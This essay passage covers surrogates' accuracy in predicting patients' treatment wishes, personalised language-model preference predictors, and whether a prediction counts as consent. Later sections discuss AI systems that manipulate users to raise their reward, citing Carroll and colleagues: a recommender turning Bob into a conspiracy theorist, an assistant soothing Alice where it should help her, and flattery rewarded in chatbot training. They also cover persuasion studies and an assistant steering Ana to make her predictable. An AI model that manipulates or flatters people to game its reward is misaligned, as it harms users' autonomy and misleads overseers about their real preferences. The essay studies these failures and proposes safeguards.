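For the first choice, chance alone would produce about 95.1% agreement, because nearly everyone wanted the drug. The surrogates closed only 18% of the gap between that figure and perfect agreement. On a fourth choice they did slightly worse than chance. The comparison is a little unfair to the surrogates, who didn't know what most patients had said.

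The evidence is mixed on whether discussing treatment beforehand makes surrogates more accurate. Shalowitz and colleagues found no improvement from earlier discussions, or from letting patients choose their own surrogate. Two small 1990s studies in the dementia table found that surrogates were more accurate after hearing about the patient's preferences or values. According to *I Wish I Knew*, discussions seem only to make surrogates less likely to say that they don't know. If so, discussions make surrogates more confident but no more accurate, and therefore worse at judging when to rely on their predictions.

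*Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* (Hammami, Abuhdeeb and colleagues, 2019) tested whether relatives can predict a person's general outlook on the end of life, rather than her view on a particular treatment. Ninety pairs of spouses, siblings, and parents and children ranked 47 statements about the end of life. Relatives didn't predict this outlook well either.

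### Predicting from the population or from the person

Shalowitz and colleagues compared surrogates with a simple rule based on surveys of Americans. The rule predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if she has at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and otherwise that she doesn't. It used no other information about the patient and was right in 78.5% of cases. Surrogates, who knew the patient, were right in 78.4% of the same cases, which were easier than those in the full review.

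Annette Rid and David Wendler developed this idea into a proposal for a Patient Preference Predictor, which would use large surveys to find how treatment preferences vary with characteristics such as age and religion. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) defend a plan for a personalised version, a language model trained on the patient's own interviews, questionnaires, health records and similar material, including emails if the patient permits. They had not yet finished or formally tested a detailed prototype. Another team, which included two critics of the plan, built a similar system with different machine-learning methods. They reported that it was up to 70.6% accurate, about as good as typical surrogates or better.

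Earp and colleagues hope for more, partly because of the 85% figure in the 2024 version of Park and colleagues' study, which they suggest would be much better than most surrogates manage. But that figure can't be compared directly with the 68% for surrogates. The 68% is the share of answers surrogates got right, while the 85% is accuracy relative to how often people gave the same answers when retested. Park's survey questions also often had more than two options, and most weren't about medicine.

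Any predictor is hard to test on real decisions. If doctors withhold treatment and the patient dies, nobody can check the prediction with her. If she recovers, her illness may have changed what she wants. Earp and colleagues therefore recommend testing on competent people's answers to hypothetical cases and, where possible, on people who are close to losing the ability to decide.

The percentage of correct predictions also doesn't show how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose that withholding treatment from a patient who wants it does 100 units of harm, and treating one who doesn't want it does 25. Doctors should then treat if the chance that she wants treatment is above 20%, the point at which both choices have an expected harm of 20. A prediction with 70% confidence that she would refuse doesn't justify withholding treatment, because it leaves a 30% chance that she wants it. For a patient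 who dreads years on a ventilator, the two harms might be reversed, and doctors should treat only if the chance is above 80%. A useful predictor would have to estimate how much each mistake would matter to the patient as well as which treatment she would choose.

Asking people early enough can avoid some of this uncertainty. Earp and colleagues discuss having a predictor draft a person's treatment instructions while she can still correct them. She would have to answer questions only where the draft was wrong. However, the choice-blindness experiments showed that people often don't notice when their answers have been swapped, so her signature on a pre-filled form would be weaker evidence than answers she had written herself.

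### Does an accurate prediction count as consent?

Suppose a surgeon has a predictor that is right 99% of the time about whether Ana would agree to an operation. If Ana is awake in the next room, the surgeon would still wrong her by relying on it instead of asking her. When Ana consents, she gives a permission that didn't exist before, which a prediction can't do, however accurate it is. Relying on the prediction also denies her the chance to ask questions first, attach conditions or change her mind.

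An unconscious patient can't consent to treatment, and her sister can only guess what she would choose. The dispute is about what makes one guess a better basis for treatment than another. Critics of Rid and Wendler's proposal argued that a prediction from demographics fails to respect a patient's autonomy even if it is correct, because it doesn't depend on her own values or reasons. The personalised predictor partly answers this objection by using information specific to her.

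Two of its critics, Starke and Jox, reply that respecting a patient also requires understanding her reasoning, which comes from knowing her and her life. Earp and colleagues answer with the example of a grandfather who wants treatment withheld if he is in a coma with less than a 25% chance of recovering his faculties. Knowing this helps his family respect his wishes even if they don't know his reasons. Earp and colleagues add that a language model could cite evidence for its predictions, such as an email in which the patient said he would never want to live in a certain condition. Relatives could check that the email exists and decide how much weight to give it, but the model's stated reason might not be what produced its prediction.

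Their reply convincingly defends using predictions as evidence, but it doesn't show that the most accurate source should have the final say. Shalowitz and colleagues point out that patients may care about who decides as well as what they decide, and that making the decision may comfort relatives or burden them. Some critics worry that families would find it hard to disagree with a number, or would feel they had to prove the machine wrong. Earp and colleagues want use of the predictor to be optional and people to remain responsible for the decision, but they accept that even an optional tool might pressure families. They favour small, controlled studies to measure this pressure before hospitals adopt predictors widely.

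Among philosophers, the dispute is about what a predictor should predict. Suppose a patient wants to live but is so afraid of needles that she would refuse a drip that could save her. Earp and colleagues agree with a critic, Schwan, that the predictor should follow her deeper values and recommend the drip. Someone must then make the normative assumption that her fear is an obstacle to what she wants and not part of it. This also complicates the tests Earp and colleagues propose, because a predictor that recommended the drip would be doing what they intend but would fail a test based on the choice she says she would make.

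Ana could give a prediction more authority in advance. Shalowitz and colleagues suggest letting people state in their instructions whether they would prefer a chosen surrogate or a population-based prediction. If Ana chose a predictor, doctors who followed it would be acting on her agreement. She still wouldn't have consented to each treatment, and she could agree sensibly only if she knew how often the predictor was wrong and about what. Without such an agreement, an accurate prediction is a good reason to treat her a particular way, but it isn't her permission.

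### When an AI gains by changing people

The assistant can ask Ana about most decisions, but asking can change the view it is trying to learn. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) treats every method of measuring preferences as an intervention on them, because people construct their answers partly from how they are asked. A single question may have a small effect, but an AI that people use every day has many opportunities to influence them, and its training may reward it for doing so.

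Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, analyse this problem with a model in which the AI's actions can change how a person scores its later actions. In their main example, a recommender system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories at first, but seeing one turns him into a believer who wants more:

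| | Bob's score for seeing one | Bob's score for being left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Before he believes | −100 | +10 |
| After he believes | +100 | −100 |

Suppose the system makes three recommendations. If it leaves Bob alone, he gives it 10 points each time, for a total of 30. If it shows him a conspiracy theory each time, he gives it −100, then +100, then +100, for a total of 100. A system that maximises the scores Bob gives at the time will therefore turn him into a conspiracy theorist. With only two recommendations, it would get 0 for showing him conspiracy theories and 20 for leaving him alone, so influencing him scores higher only if there are at least three.

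The result depends on which Bob does the scoring:

| Who scores all three recommendations | Left alone | Shown conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | 30 | −300 |
| Bob as he is each time | 30 | 100 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 30 | 300 |

Using the earlier Bob's scores protects him here, but relying on a person's earlier self has a drawback. If Bob had already believed in conspiracy theories when the system learned his preferences, it would keep showing them to him, and would try to win him back if he began to doubt them. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. In another of their examples, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An AI that served the earlier Derek would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became.

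Serving the later self allows for growth, but it also gives the AI the strongest incentive to manipulate, because the AI can shape the person who will judge it. Carroll and colleagues describe an assistant that Alice asks to keep her away from unhealthy food. If its training rewards her eventual satisfaction, it may learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up content with a result that would have horrified her at the start. They think the usual way of training chatbots resembles serving the later self, because annotators judge an answer after reading it, when flattery or a confident tone may already have influenced them.

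Requiring both selves to agree would prevent these harms. The AI could then act only if every version of the person would like the result at least as much as if it had done nothing, so it would have to leave Bob alone. But Carroll and colleagues use the same scores for Diana, who is slumped on the sofa and doesn't want her AI trainer to bother her. If it gets her to exercise, she feels energetic and is glad that it did. Under this standard the trainer couldn't nudge her, even though many people would welcome that kind of influence. Because the scores are identical, no formula that uses only them can allow the nudge and rule out the conspiracy theories, so someone has to judge which changes are good for people.

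Making the AI maximize only the score for its next action doesn't solve the problem either. It would remove the incentive to influence Bob, because the first score for doing so is negative, but the AI would still show people clickbait, which scores highly at first and destroys their trust later.

An assistant could also make Ana easier to predict by influencing her. It puts the chance that she will choose B at 57%, because B leads A by 0.3 points. If it asks her several questions about what happens to children when a parent dies, B's lead might grow to 3 points, and under the Bradley-Terry formula she would then choose B 95% of the time. The assistant's accuracy would rise from 57% to 95%, although it would have learned nothing about the view she held before. If a wrong choice carries a loss of 100 and asking carries a loss of 5, the assistant could also stop asking her, because the expected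 loss from acting would now be just below 5.

### How far an AI can move people

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured what happens when an AI tries to change people's minds. In their main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes. The changes, compared with a chat about something unrelated, were:

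| Persuader | Change in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The debaters had chosen the issues, researched them for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. In a separate experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with an unrelated chat, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

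The AI's advantage came largely from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. This limit also reduced the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12, and that number was closely related to how persuasive a conversation was. The number of accurate claims was a weaker predictor, and participants mostly couldn't tell when a persuader's claims were false.

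These AIs were instructed to persuade, so the results don't show how much an ordinary interview changes people. The study of five-minute interviews described earlier found no overall shift in people's verdicts. Hackenburg's participants had also volunteered for online studies and were talking to a stranger. The experiments do show that a short conversation with a current AI can change people's views substantially if something leads it to try.

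Most of the effect had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. If an assistant persuades Ana to favour B and records her answer that afternoon, it may still be acting on that answer long after she has returned to her old view. An assistant that she uses every day could also renew the effect before it faded, but these experiments didn't test that.

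### Helping someone reflect without steering her

No interviewer can entirely avoid influencing the person they interview. Asking Ana whether she has considered the patients' children may change her answer, and that may be the help she needs. Teachers and therapists influence people deliberately, and their students and clients often want them to. Kanwal and Tran propose that an AI's influence on preferences should be endorsed on reflection by the people it affects, soundly based on evidence, and kept within limits that prevent manipulation.

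Endorsement can't be enough by itself, because Bob endorses his new beliefs. Accuracy isn't enough either, because an interviewer could sway Ana using only true statements, by giving her ten facts about bereaved children and one about patients' equal claims to treatment. She also couldn't examine 37 claims properly in 14 minutes. Slower, shorter messages would give her more time to think of objections, though even the slowed-down AI was about as persuasive as a coached champion debater.

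A more useful distinction is whether her conclusion depends on what the interviewer expects or wants. Researchers could test this by randomly telling some copies of the interviewer that the person will probably choose A and others that she will probably choose B, without instructing any of them to persuade her. If 60% of people chose B after talking to an interviewer told to expect B, and 45% did after talking to one told to expect A, the 15-point gap would measure how much the interviewer's expectation steered them. The test wouldn't detect a bias that both versions shared, such as always bringing up the topic of children first, so the researchers would also need to vary the order of topics and include people who answered without an interview.

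Developers can remove some of an assistant's incentive to steer Ana. They could score its predictions only against answers she gave before talking to it, and avoid rewarding it for how satisfied she is afterwards. They could also have a different system ask her again some weeks later. If she had returned to her original answer, that would be a reason not to treat the first change as settled. It wouldn't prove manipulation, since most of the changes after the deliberative weekend in Dallas faded too. Ana could set some of these conditions herself when she chooses her reflection procedure, but a persuasive assistant shouldn't help her choose them.

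These precautions make it easier to compare Ana's views before and after a conversation. She has no earlier view on whether the two copies of one patient count as one person or two, but asking her lets her decide. The assistant can help by giving her the arguments for each answer, in random order and at a pace she can follow, and by not revealing its prediction until she has answered.
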